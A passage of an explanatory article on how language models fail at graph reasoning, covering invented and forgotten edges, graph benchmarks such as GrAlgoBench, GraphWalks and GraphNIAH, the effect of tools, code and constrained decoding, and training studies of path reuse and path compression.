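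The researchers searched the text of the false "impossible" answers for invented edges, meaning edges that weren't in the prompt. They then checked whether adding these edges to the graph would make the answer correct. OpenAI doesn't show o3-mini's reasoning, so for that model they could search only the explanation it gave afterwards.

On the 12-node graphs, invented edges accounted for most of o3-mini's false "impossible" answers in both wordings. They accounted for most of Grok's in the party wording and 9 of 24 with numbered nodes. Over the whole experiment, they explained a substantial part of every model's wrong answers, and the vast majority for some models. Grok's reasoning contained invented edges considerably more often on 12 nodes than on eight, in both wordings.

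The models made more errors on graphs with more edges, even when the number of nodes stayed the same. In a side experiment on eight-node graphs, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 always did worse on graphs with 20 edges than on otherwise similar ones with 19. A longer list of edges gives a model more to misread. Extra edges also leave fewer spare colours, so an invented edge is more likely to change the answer.

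On the 12-node graphs, both models invented the edge between the last two nodes, 10 and 11, more often than any other. In the party wording, this was the friendship between Kathy and Larry, the 11th and 12th people in alphabetical order. The researchers suggest that models may more easily confuse items that have higher numbers or come later in an ordering. The layout of the prompt is another possible explanation. A sorted list of pairs would end with 10 and 11 if that edge existed, and a model reciting the list may add that pair at the end.

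Whichever explanation is right, these invented edges differ from those in the Wikipedia game, where GPT-4.1 linked pages on related subjects. No fact about the world makes it likely that Kathy knows Larry, so that edge looks plausible only as part of the list.

### Whether the invented edges cause the wrong answers

An invented edge in a model's written reasoning may not be the reason for its answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati's laboratory found in 2025 that replacing a model's correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task. If a model can give right answers with wrong reasoning text, errors in that text are uncertain evidence of why it gave a wrong answer.

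The colouring researchers therefore ran a test that doesn't depend on reading the text. They made 400 colourable graphs of eight nodes with 20 to 23 edges. Each graph had at least one missing edge that would make the colouring impossible if added. They made another set in the same way, but with that missing edge always between nodes 6 and 7, where earlier results suggested models were especially likely to invent one. If invented edges cause wrong answers, errors should be more common on the dense graphs than on ordinary ones, and more common still when the missing edge is between 6 and 7.

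Almost every model followed this pattern in both wordings. On the original graphs, most false "impossible" errors by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok at its low setting had causes other than invented edges. On the new sets, invented edges could explain a much larger share of these errors.

A graph in which a randomly chosen pair is dangerous probably has several dangerous pairs, so the set with the trap at 6 and 7 may contain tighter graphs, which could weaken this result. Renumbering the same graphs, for example to put the trap at 0 and 3, would show whether the position matters.

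A side experiment makes the problem look smaller. The researchers estimated how easily each graph could be coloured one node at a time without changing an earlier colour. They expected models to fail more on graphs where this rarely works, because those require searching. But o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer errors on them. The researchers could not explain the result, but it suggests that searching among possible colourings was not the main weakness.

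They propose that the models fail to distinguish the prompt from their own unfinished reasoning. Once a model writes a false edge into its reasoning, it may treat the edge as one of the given facts. Written steps would then help a model search, but they would also let its mistakes carry into later steps.

### Forgotten edges

The colouring experiment counted only invented edges, because a search of the text can't reliably find forgotten ones. An invented edge appears in the text and can be checked against the prompt. If a model never mentions a real edge, it may have forgotten the edge, used it without comment, or not needed it. The experiment therefore shows that invention explains many false "impossible" answers, but not whether models invent edges more often than they forget them. Forgetting an edge may also do no harm, since a dense graph that can't be coloured usually still can't be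 coloured without that edge.

Rameshkumar and colleagues counted both kinds by hand in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on path questions. They read 20 cases in which the model answered that no path existed and 20 in which it gave a wrong path. The graphs had at least 900 nodes, far more than those in the colouring test. One case could contain several kinds of mistake.

| Mistake in the reasoning | "No path" answers | Wrong paths |
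|---|---|---|
| Forgot a needed edge partway along | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Missed an edge at the start node | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Invented an edge | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Most of the false "no path" answers came from failures to recall edges. In one, R1 wrote that the edge from node 860 to node 227 wasn't listed, although it had stated that edge earlier. It then searched the remaining branches correctly, reached dead ends, and reported that no path existed.

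The test's design partly explains why so many of the wrong paths contain invented edges. Each graph has exactly one route from start to target, so any other route that reaches the target must contain an invented edge. A more telling result is that in 11 of these 20 cases, the model had also forgotten a real edge. Once it forgets an edge on the only route, the graph as it remembers it has no true path, and it must either report no path or make one up. GPT-4 faced the same choice when Dai and colleagues tested it on unconnected nodes.

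The 40 cases are a sample of one model's failures, so they don't show how often either mistake occurs. They do suggest that a tester who counts only invented edges will miss the most common mistake, which is forgetting a real edge. A "no path" answer doesn't show whether the model forgot an edge, and a model may invent an edge in a route because it forgot a real one.

### Nine tasks on real networks

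*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces GrAlgoBench, the widest test of reasoning models on small and medium graphs. Its 2,700 problems are built from real networks and cover nine tasks at six graph sizes, from 8–15 nodes to 121–160, with 50 problems for each task at each size. Graphs in the largest size group have about 408 edges on average.

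Three of the tasks require a search. One is to count the nodes within k hops of a given street in London's road network, although a published example covers only the streets exactly four hops away, as in *ImplicitHop*. Another is to find the diameter of a sample from DBpedia. In a published example with eight entities, the most distant pairs are three hops apart. One such pair is the company Clickteam and the commune of Vendrest, which are connected through Paris and France. The third task is to count the routes through a tree whose weights add up to more than a given total.

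Most models answered each problem eight times, and the more expensive ones answered four times. A problem counts as solved under the lenient score if any attempt was right, and under the majority score only if the most common answer was right. The table gives majority scores for the three search tasks together, in percent.

| Model | 31–50 nodes | 51–80 | 81–120 | 121–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 96 | 89 | 52 | 28 |
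| GPT-OSS-120B | 78 | 56 | 41 | 19 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 69 | 51 | 21 | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 35 | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5 mini | not tested | not tested | 53 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 46 | 37 |

The strongest open model, Qwen3-235B with reasoning, was close to perfect at 31–50 nodes, with a majority score of 97% over all nine tasks. Above 120 nodes, most models fell below 50% over all nine tasks, even on the lenient score. The lenient score rises with the number of attempts, so Qwen3-32B could reach its 47% with only a 7.6% chance of being right on each attempt, if all the problems were equally hard. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show where the strongest models of late 2026 begin to fail.

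The two rows for Qwen3-32B compare the model with and without written reasoning. Reasoning roughly doubled or tripled its score up to 120 nodes and added two points at 121–160 nodes.

Qwen3-32B's majority score on counting nodes within k hops fell from 100% at 8–15 nodes to 83%, 66%, 47%, 20% and 10% at successively larger sizes. Under the lenient score, many models did better on finding the diameter, even though it should be harder because it requires the distances from every node, not just one. At 51–80 nodes, the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 87% of the diameter problems and 63% of the counting problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the diameter being a classic problem that appears often in training data.

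Guessing is a simpler explanation. The diameter of a small sample is a small number, so a model has a good chance of guessing it at least once in eight attempts. Under the majority score, the order of the two tasks reverses, and QwQ-32B scores 37% on the diameter and 43% on counting nodes.

A larger graph makes the search harder and the text longer. To separate the two effects, the researchers kept the graph at 80 nodes and 200 edges and lengthened only the node names, which stretched the prompt from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. In the task of finding the heaviest triangle (the three connected nodes with the highest total weight), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 100% to 22% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 68% to 10%. The problem had not changed, so the models were failing to find or retain what the text contained. The same failure probably explains part of the drop on larger graphs.

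The way the edges were arranged also mattered more than the researchers suggest when they conclude that performance is largely independent of format. At 31–50 nodes, Qwen3-32B's majority score on counting nodes was 67% with a list of edges and 100% with a list of each node's neighbours. Dai and colleagues had found a similar pattern in GPT-4.

### What went wrong in the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues then sorted the mistakes in the wrong answers into types. Language models did nearly all of this work. Qwen2.5-72B grouped each answer's paragraphs into sections, and o3-mini labelled the errors in each section. Three postgraduate students with experience in competitive programming reviewed a subset of the labels and found them consistent with their own judgement. Without an agreement rate, it is hard to say how far the shares would move if people did all the labelling. For Qwen3-32B on the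 search tasks, they were:

| Type of mistake | Share of labelled errors |
|---|---|
| Repetition that adds nothing | 37.7% |
| Carrying out the method wrongly | 35.3% |
| Misremembering nodes or edges | just over 21% |
| Choosing a wrong or inefficient method | 5.5% |

The model nearly always chose the right method. Its mistakes in carrying out the method were mostly wrong updates, such as adding the wrong node to the list of those visited, and omissions, such as failing to check one of a node's neighbours. Excluding repetition, which doesn't by itself make an answer wrong, misremembering accounts for about a third of the errors. For models with reasoning switched off, misremembering made up as much as 42.6% of the errors on some types of task, so written reasoning seems to reduce it without removing it.

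Misremembering covers both invented and forgotten nodes and edges, so the 21% is not a rate of invention. The published worked example is one of forgetting. The graph has 15 London streets, and the question is how many are exactly four hops from Westwell Road Approach. Qwen3-32B ran a correct breadth-first search through the first three layers. The third layer included Ellison Road, which has seven neighbours, but the model listed only six. It left out Cleveland Road, although the intersection of the two roads is the first one in the prompt. Cleveland Road is the only street at distance 4, so the model answered 0 instead of 1.

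The labels for this case include a memory error for the incomplete list, an omission for the street the search never reached, and a misjudged condition for the conclusion that the fourth layer was empty. All three errors come from one missing edge. If the labelling was similar elsewhere, the shares include both slips and their consequences, and misreading the graph may cause more than 21% of the failures.

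A model could catch such a slip by rereading the list in the prompt. Reasoning models often check themselves, and Zhang and colleagues measured how well this works. They split the reasoning at words that often mark a change of mind, such as "wait" and "but", and used Qwen2.5-72B to identify which pieces were checks and whether each check had worked. In most cases, fewer than 30% of the checks found an earlier error. The rest mainly repeated previous steps or added irrelevant material.

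Some of those checks had no error to find. The researchers call a check effective when it correctly identifies an earlier error, so confirming a correct step counts as a failure. The more relevant measure for accuracy is the share of actual errors that a model catches, which would require counting the errors first. But a check that repeats the earlier steps is unlikely to find a missing edge, because it starts from the same incomplete list of neighbours.

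## Very long graphs, and the effect of letting the model run code

GrAlgoBench's largest graphs had 160 nodes. Other tests use much longer prompts, up to the million tokens that some models now accept. A short program can easily search a graph that long, so a developer can also give the model tools or let it write code. This usually raises scores, but a right answer is then weaker evidence that the model can follow a graph by itself.

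### GraphWalks

OpenAI released GraphWalks in April 2025 together with GPT-4.1, its first model to accept a million tokens. Each prompt contains a long list of directed edges between nodes with meaningless hexadecimal labels (made of the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f).

There are two kinds of question. In a search question, the model gets a starting node and a depth, and has to return every node at exactly that depth. In a parents question, it gets one node and has to return every node with an edge leading to it. In the graph of invented countries, where each edge runs from a fact's subject to its object, the nodes at depth 3 from Arden are Farrow and the Northern Pact, and the parents of Farrow are Eskova and Delphine.

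According to *GraphWalks benchmark*, a guide to running the test, the score is the F1 measure over sets of nodes. For two sets this comes to

F1 = 2 × (nodes in both sets) / (nodes in the answer + nodes in the correct set).

If a model answers the Arden question with Farrow, the Northern Pact and Delphine, it has named both correct nodes and one incorrect node. Its score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2), or 0.8. Exact match would give this answer zero.

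Partial credit makes an average hard to interpret. An average F1 of 79% could come from 79 perfect answers and 21 that score zero, or from 100 answers that each leave out about a third of the nodes. As with questions that ask only for a distance, the score also doesn't show what caused a mistake. The model might have reached Delphine by inventing an edge, or by following fact 3 backwards and losing count of the layers.

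### Scores from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's 2025 announcement reports percentage scores separately for prompts below and above 128,000 tokens. It gives scores above that length only for the GPT-4.1 models.

| Model | Search, below 128k | Search, above 128k | Parents, below 128k | Parents, above 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 72.3 | | 72.6 | |
| o1 (reasoning) | 62.0 | | 50.9 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7 | 19.0 | 58.0 | 25.0 |
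| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.7 | 15.0 | 60.5 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o | 41.7 | | 35.4 | |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 25.0 | 2.9 | 9.4 | 5.6 |

A parents question requires no search, since it can be answered in one pass by collecting every line that ends in the node's name. GPT-4.1 still did slightly worse on these questions than on search questions below 128,000 tokens, and its score fell 33 points on longer prompts. Much of the difficulty in 2025 was therefore in finding the right lines. Reasoning models were far ahead of ordinary ones on small graphs, but here the reasoning model o1 only matched GPT-4.1 on search and did worse on parents.

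Scores have risen a lot since then. AI Stats, a site that collects developers' published results, lists 78.3% for GPT-5 and 93% for GPT-5.4 on search questions below 128,000 tokens. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave F1 scores on search questions for much longer prompts:

| Model | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.7 | 77.1 |
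| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.3 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

All seven models scored higher at 256,000 tokens than any model in the 2025 table did below 128,000. The two tables aren't exactly comparable, because the lengths differ and the earlier announcement doesn't explain how its "accuracy" scores treat partly correct answers. The models in the newer table presumably worked from the text alone, since OpenAI marks other tests in the same announcement when a model had tools. The newer table also predates GPT-6 Astra, so it probably understates what the best models can do now.

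Finding the right lines is no longer the main problem for the strongest of these models. According to Agentpedia, which relays figures from Anthropic's system card (the company's report on a model's abilities and risks), Mythos 5 scores 97.5% on parents questions at a million tokens, 18 points more than on search questions of the same length. Opus 4.8 scores 83.3% on parents questions and 68.1% on search questions.

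Small reading errors could account for most of the gap, so Mythos 5 is not necessarily bad at searching. A search question requires many look-ups, and at 97.5% accuracy each, nine in a row would all succeed about 80% of the time. This comparison is rough because of partial credit.

### Citations too recent to remember

In GraphWalks, a longer prompt always means a larger graph. GraphNIAH separates the two by hiding real citations in unrelated text ("NIAH" is short for "needle in a haystack"). Tran and Saparov generate the questions with a program that works in four steps:

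1. For a question about a target h hops away, it finds a chain of 3h + 1 recent papers, each linked by a citation to the next. The middle third is the true path. The outer thirds are false trails, so a search that sets off in the wrong direction from either end can go on for h hops and find nothing.
2. It adds papers that cite, or are cited by, papers already in the group, until the group has between 100 and 250. It favours papers that have already gained neighbours, because in real networks a few papers collect most of the citations.
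3. It builds at least one more group in the same way. If the answer is "no", the target is in this other group, so nothing about the target's surroundings gives the answer away.
4. It writes out the papers with their titles, authors and reference lists, and mixes them with computer code, essays, old books, Wikipedia passages or more groups of citations to reach the required length.

The program never adds a paper that would close a loop, so there is only one route between any two papers in a group. A shortest-path question would require a model to compare routes and rule out a shorter one, but here it only has to keep searching until it finds the target. For a target 31 hops away, the chain alone has 94 papers.

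Two papers from different groups may well be connected through papers that the prompt leaves out, but the correct answer depends only on the citations shown. Titles can help a model guess, since papers on the same subject are more likely to be in the same group.

All eight models did worse on longer paths, but their scores started to fall at different points. GPT-5.6 Luna and the three Qwen3.5 models got 63–66% of questions right at three hops and 39–48% at seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined more slowly, from 71% at three hops to 52% at 31, and Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 75% to 41%.

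Group size mattered most when a model had to count all the papers it could reach. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 79% of the counts right for groups of 100 papers and 25% for groups of 250. If it had been equally reliable on each paper at both sizes, its accuracy would have fallen only to about 55%. It probably became less reliable per paper as the group grew, although each size had only about 33 counting questions, so chance could explain part of the difference.

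The counting questions are also scored much more harshly than GraphWalks. A model that finds 95 of 99 reachable papers scores zero for its count, but it would earn an F1 of 0.98 for listing those 95. This helps explain how GPT-5.6 Luna scored 81.3% on GraphWalks but got none of GraphNIAH's counts right. According to Tran and Saparov, the weaker models' counts were far too low, which is another sign that these models stopped searching early.

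Adding unrelated text made little difference. When the prompts grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens and the graphs stayed the same size, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, which could be chance, and Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Luna improved from 38% at low effort to 48% at high effort, but wrote eight times as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71%, 75% and 66% at low, medium and high effort.

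### Moving through a graph with tools

A model that can look up one node at a time doesn't need the graph in its prompt. *GraphWalk* (Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman, 2026), which is unrelated to OpenAI's GraphWalks, compared the two approaches on mazes and invented knowledge graphs.

The mazes have 10 × 10 cells, half of them walls, and the way out is at least 15 steps long. Each cell is a node, and edges join neighbouring cells. In the reading condition, the model sees the whole maze as text and writes a route. In the tool condition, it calls two tools. One lists the open cells next to a given cell, and the other returns the connected route through the cells the model has visited.

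The knowledge graphs have up to 100 nodes, and every name in them is a random string of four to eight letters that isn't a word. Each of the 12 types of question is asked about ten different graphs. Some are simple look-ups or counts, some are about what is reachable within a few hops, and others combine conditions, such as nodes connected to one kind of item but not to another. The tools can find a node by one of its properties, list its neighbours, list the values a property takes, and record a thought. The table gives the number of correct answers.

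| Model | Mazes, reading (of 10) | Mazes, tools (of 10) | Graphs, reading (of 120) | Graphs, tools (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 6 | 18 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 10 | 21 | 35 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 10 | | 27 | |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 10 | | 59 | |

When the ordinary models only read the maze, their routes often included invented edges, either jumping between cells that don't touch or going through walls. Such errors are rarely possible with tools, because the second tool assembles the route and accepts only steps between neighbouring cells. The tools also record which cells the model has visited and show each cell's straight-line distance to the exit.

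The model still has to choose where to go next and when to turn back. GPT-4.1 did this efficiently, averaging about 21 tool calls per maze. But a simple program that visits every reachable cell would also solve all ten mazes, so the perfect score is better evidence that the model keeps searching than that it plans well.

The gains on the knowledge graphs came mostly from questions that don't require a search. Across the five ordinary models, tools raised the total from 72 correct answers to 130. Half of the 58 extra answers were to questions that ask for nodes with a given property, which one of the tools finds directly. On questions about which nodes of some type are reachable from a given node, the models got 24 out of 50 right by reading and 27 with tools. No model, with or without tools, correctly answered the questions that ask for paths of varying length between two kinds of node.

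Ghandi and colleagues take the drop in wrong items as a sign that tools reduce hallucination. For GPT-4.1, the number fell from 1,006 to 232. But the average share of correct items in its answers also fell, from 0.52 to 0.47, so the model may have just listed fewer items. A wrong item can also be a real node that doesn't fit the question, rather than an invented one.

Tools had a clearer benefit on larger graphs. GPT-4.1 with tools answered 29% of the questions correctly at 100 nodes and 27% at 500. The accuracy of the reasoning model o4-mini, which had to read the graph, fell from 49% to 4%, although the whole graph still fitted in its prompt. The larger graphs also had more node types and properties, which may have contributed to the drop. A model with tools retrieves only a small part of the graph, which is probably why size hardly affected its accuracy.

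### Writing a program to find the distance

A model can write a program that does the whole search instead of requesting neighbours one node at a time. Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Prompts*, tested this on 100 random graphs of 50 nodes. The model had to give the length of the shortest path between the nodes in each of 100 pairs per graph. In one condition the prompt described everything within two hops of the start node, in another the model explored with tools, and in the third it ran its own code on a table of the graph.

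The table gives the average squared error, so an answer off by one hop counts as 1 and an answer off by two hops counts as 4.

| True distance | Prompt showing two hops | Tools | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2.02 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 2.29 | 2.46 | 0.00 |
| 5 or more | 2.05 | 2.37 | 0.00 |

The prompt's failure from three hops onwards follows from its design. The target isn't in the text, so the model has to guess, and a model of any ability would have to do the same. (The paper also gives an overall error of 2.82 for this condition, which must be a mistake because it is higher than the error at any single distance.)

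At four hops, the model with tools did slightly worse than the model that couldn't see the target. Both did worse at that distance than a model that always answered 4 when it didn't find the target within two hops, which would have had an error of 0 at four hops and 1 at three. Step-by-step access gave the model all the facts it needed, but it had to keep track of the layers itself and couldn't do so reliably.

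With code, the model only has to write a breadth-first search, a standard textbook exercise, and the computer runs it without mistakes. The zero in every row therefore shows that the model recognised the problem, chose the right procedure and applied it to the right two nodes, but not that it can track a graph itself. The program would work equally well on 50 nodes or 50,000, given enough time and memory.

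### Reading and code on the same graphs

Finkelshtein and colleagues put only part of the graph in the prompt, so their experiment can't show how much worse models do when they read a graph than when they run code on it, given the same information. GraphGym (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026, *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*) makes that comparison on graphs of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 nodes. Writing out a sparse graph takes about 9,000 tokens for 1,000 nodes and about 117,000 for 10,000 nodes.

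GraphGym has 202 tasks. The designers started from 40 classical graph problems, including shortest paths, and 60 programming exercises from LeetCode, and had a language model combine up to four of them into each task. A language model also wrote the reference solutions. About 20% of these contained errors at first, and people tested and corrected them.

The models answered in three ways. They read the graph in the prompt and reasoned in words, read it in the prompt and wrote a program, or wrote a program that loads the graph from a file. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over six families of models.

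| Nodes | Reasoning in words | Code, graph in the prompt | Code, graph in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.7 | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| 100 | 38.8 | 52.3 | 74.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.8 | 23.1 | 71.4 |
| 10,000 | 10.4 | 14.2 | 46.3 |

At ten nodes, models that wrote code scored the same whether the graph was in the prompt or in a file. At 1,000 nodes, they scored 48 points higher with the file. Scores with the file still fell at 10,000 nodes, mainly because programs ran out of time or memory. These failures differ from misreading a graph, although the models might have avoided them by choosing a faster method.

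The middle column seems puzzling, because a correct program should work on a graph of any size. Part of the explanation might be that the program has to contain the graph, and the models extracted it correctly from the prompt only 54.5% of the time. GPT-4 also had trouble copying Dai and colleagues' edge lists. If a copying error adds an invented edge or leaves out a real one, even a correct search runs on the wrong graph.

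But the middle column leaves out copying errors. Its scores cover only the part of the program that solves the problem, and the average over all 15 models is 39.0%. The average was 24.5% when the copied graph also had to be right, and 63.1% when the graph was in a file. So having a long list of edges in the prompt made the models write worse programs, even when copying errors weren't counted. The models may have lost track of the task in the long text, or used up their output on writing out edges. For some of the smaller models, the largest graphs may not have fitted in the prompt.

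The tasks also test how well models recognise a graph problem. Each task has a version in graph terms and a version told as a story, such as a practical problem that never mentions nodes or edges. With the graph in a file, the models scored only 3.5 points lower on the stories, so choosing the procedure is a fairly small obstacle for familiar problems. On ten-node graphs, a strong model solved 97.8% of the classical problems with code, since software libraries solve many of them in one command. On the LeetCode problems, which such libraries cover less well, strong models scored between 72.5% and 85%.

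These averages cover many kinds of graph problem, so they don't show how often the models found a shortest path. Most of the tested models were open ones with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the strongest closed one was o4-mini from 2025. Newer models would probably do better in all three columns. The file's advantage should shrink as models get better at reading long prompts, though GraphWalks suggests it hasn't disappeared.

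### Letting the model write only real routes

Developers can also prevent invented edges without letting the model run code, by using constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time by giving every possible token a probability, and ordinary software then picks one. In constrained decoding, the software first sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to one.

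*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo et al., 2024) stores routes from the knowledge graph in a prefix tree, where routes with the same beginning share a branch. While the model writes a route, it can only choose tokens that continue along a branch of the tree.

Suppose a model is writing a route from Arden to Farrow, can follow facts in either direction, and treats each name as a single token. After "Arden" it gives Delphine a probability of 0.5, the Coast League 0.2 and Belmar 0.1, with the rest spread over other words. No fact joins Arden to Delphine, so the software removes that option along with the other words. The Coast League now has a probability of 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, and Belmar has 0.33. If the software picks the Coast League, the step that the model's top choice skipped, the model can continue to Delphine and then to Farrow, which completes a shortest path.

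The constraint doesn't prevent a bad choice between real edges. The model could still write the four-hop route through Belmar, Eskova and the Northern Pact, or go to the Northern Pact and stop there. If the start and target are unconnected, the model has to write a real route to somewhere else, unless the tree also has a branch for "no path". GPT-4 often invented routes between unconnected nodes, and with this constraint it would have produced true but irrelevant ones. The constraint also blocks true connections that are missing from the graph.

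The model's remaining work depends on which routes the tree contains. If the tree holds every route of up to four hops from Arden, the model has to choose among them. If it holds only routes that end at Farrow, every answer is a valid path, and if it holds only the shortest ones, a model that picks at random gets a perfect score. In the last two cases, the program that built the tree has already done the search. A score from constrained decoding is therefore hard to interpret without the score from picking at random on the same tree. The method also suits short routes better than the 31-hop paths in GraphNIAH, because if every node has ten neighbours, the tree can hold 10,000 four-hop routes from a single start.

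With this method, the routes never contain invented edges, so counting them doesn't measure the model. A tester could instead record how much probability the software removes at each step. In the example, the model put half of its probability on an edge that doesn't exist. The average of this figure over many questions would show how strongly the model still tends to invent edges.

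## How invented edges arise in models trained on paths

The tendency to give probability to edges that don't exist must come from training, but outsiders can't check what text a commercial model was trained on. If GPT-4 wrongly links two countries that share an alliance, it may have read a false claim, confused two facts or guessed. To trace such errors to a cause, researchers train small models on paths through graphs they control. They know every edge and every training path, and they can change one thing and train again. But these models have learned only paths, so a chatbot may make similar mistakes for other reasons.

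### Following a memorised route against the prompt

*When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, identifies two ways in which invented edges arise. The first is path reuse, in which a model follows a memorised route even though the facts in the prompt rule it out.

Researchers made a random graph of ten nodes, including each possible edge with probability 0.4. They left out nodes and edges to get 225,808 smaller graphs, which gave them nearly four million examples. Each example lists the edges of one smaller graph, names a start and a target, and gives a path between them. They then trained a small model from scratch on some of these examples.

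Suppose the full graph consists of the eight facts about invented countries, with edges that can be followed in either direction, and one prompt leaves out fact 4, the border between Belmar and Eskova. The correct route from Arden to Farrow then goes through the Coast League. A model that answers "Arden, Belmar, Eskova, Farrow" is using an edge that exists in the full graph but not in the prompt.

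Early in training, the model often made this mistake. It learned the full graph before it learned to obey the prompt. When the researchers used 0.1% of the examples, a few thousand, it never properly learned to obey the prompt. Its error on the training examples (training loss) kept falling, but its accuracy on new questions stopped improving.

Since the researchers changed only the amount of data, this is causal evidence that too little data makes path reuse persist, at least in this experiment. Memorising the graph also helps in this experiment, because all the prompts use the same ten nodes and every edge comes from the same graph. A model that knows the graph can rule out most wrong answers before reading the prompt. Path reuse can't explain errors on benchmarks that give each question a new random graph with meaningless labels, because memorising routes from one graph doesn't help with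 the next.

### Replacing several hops with one

The second way is path compression, in which a model replaces several hops with a direct edge that does not exist. Here the model receives only the start and target, so it has to write the path from memory.

The graphs have 1,000 nodes divided into communities. Two nodes in the same community are joined with probability p_in, and two in different communities with probability p_out. The researchers trained a six-layer model on 90% of the shortest paths and tested it on the rest, counting a path as correct only if all its edges exist. The table gives the percentage of correct paths after 1, 7 and 49 epochs (passes through the training data), averaged over three runs.

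| Communities | p_in | p_out | Epoch 1 | Epoch 7 | Epoch 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 98.3 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 90.4 | 97.9 | 88.8 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 96.7 | 97.8 | 89.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 95.2 | 95.9 | 85.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 83.1 |

In every row, accuracy rose until epoch 7 and was lower by epoch 49. In the last row, the share of wrong paths grew from 3% to about 17%. The third row is less certain, because its final scores varied widely between runs. (The paper's text describes some of these graphs as having 1,000 communities, which must be a slip, since each community would then contain a single node.)

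The researchers measured the distance from each wrong node to the node before it. The most common distance was three hops, which they take as a sign of compression. But a node in the graph they analysed has about 11 neighbours, so roughly 60% of all nodes are three hops away from it, and a model that picked wrong nodes at random would also land three hops away most often. They also report that the model tends to jump to nodes with many outgoing edges, but this preference was negligible by the end of training, when the nodes it jumped to were only 0.025 standard deviations above average in outgoing edges.

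Path length is better evidence. The ratio of predicted to true path length fell during training for three different model designs, and adding layers didn't prevent the decline. Random errors would not usually make paths shorter.

Further training can recover some of the lost accuracy. In one experiment, the accuracy of a model trained on only half of the paths fell from 85% after one epoch to 68% after six. The researchers then trained it on another 20% of the paths in two ways. Training it to imitate correct paths raised accuracy by up to about 20 points, but sometimes made the most overtrained model much worse. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using real edges raised accuracy by up to about 30 points and worked more consistently.

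The researchers also tested text closer to ordinary writing. They took paths through a graph of 500 invented people, gave each edge one of 40 relations such as "friend" or "coworker", and had a Gemini model write a story of about 80 words for each path. New models trained on these stories left out the fewest people early in training and more later. This is weaker evidence of invention, because a story that leaves out a person doesn't necessarily claim that the people on either side in the path know each other.

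### A simplified model of the skipped step

According to the researchers, a model learns which nodes tend to appear near each other in paths, and partly confuses this with which nodes are joined. In the path Arden → Coast League → Delphine → Farrow, Delphine comes two places after Arden. A model that sees many such paths may learn that Delphine tends to appear soon after Arden, and then write it directly after Arden.

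*When Do Hallucinations Arise?* expresses this as a mixture. The probability that the model writes node y after node x is

P(y | x) = λ₁T(x, y) + λ₂T²(x, y) + … + λ_K Tᴷ(x, y).

T(x, y) is the chance of reaching y from x in one random step. It is 1/outdeg(x) if an edge leads from x to y and 0 otherwise, where outdeg(x) is the number of edges leading out of x. T²(x, y) is the chance of being at y after two random steps from x, and so on up to K steps. The weights λ₁ to λ_K show how much the model relies on each number of steps. A model that had learned only the edges would have λ₁ = 1 and all other weights equal to 0.

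Suppose λ₁ is 0.7 and λ₂ is 0.3, and a path can follow facts in either direction. One step from Arden leads to Belmar or the Coast League, so each gets a probability of 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.35. Two steps lead back to Arden half the time and to Eskova or Delphine a quarter of the time each. Delphine therefore gets 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.075, although no fact joins it to Arden. The most likely next nodes are still real neighbours, but sampling from these probabilities would give Delphine or Eskova 15% of the time.

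A node u that is two hops from v becomes more likely than a true neighbour of v if

λ₂/λ₁ > 1 / Σ 1/outdeg(m),

where the sum runs over every node m that lies between v and u. (The proof assumes that two steps from v can't end at that neighbour.) Only the Coast League lies between Arden and Delphine, and it has two edges, so λ₂ would have to be more than twice λ₁. If the two countries shared ten such alliances, the sum would be 5 and λ₂ would need to be only a fifth of λ₁. The model would then prefer the invented edge with the weights above. This resembles the direct links between countries with a shared property in KG-LLM-Bench, although there the facts were in the prompt. An organisation with 100 members would add only 0.01 to the sum, so the formula predicts fewer skips through large organisations than through small ones.

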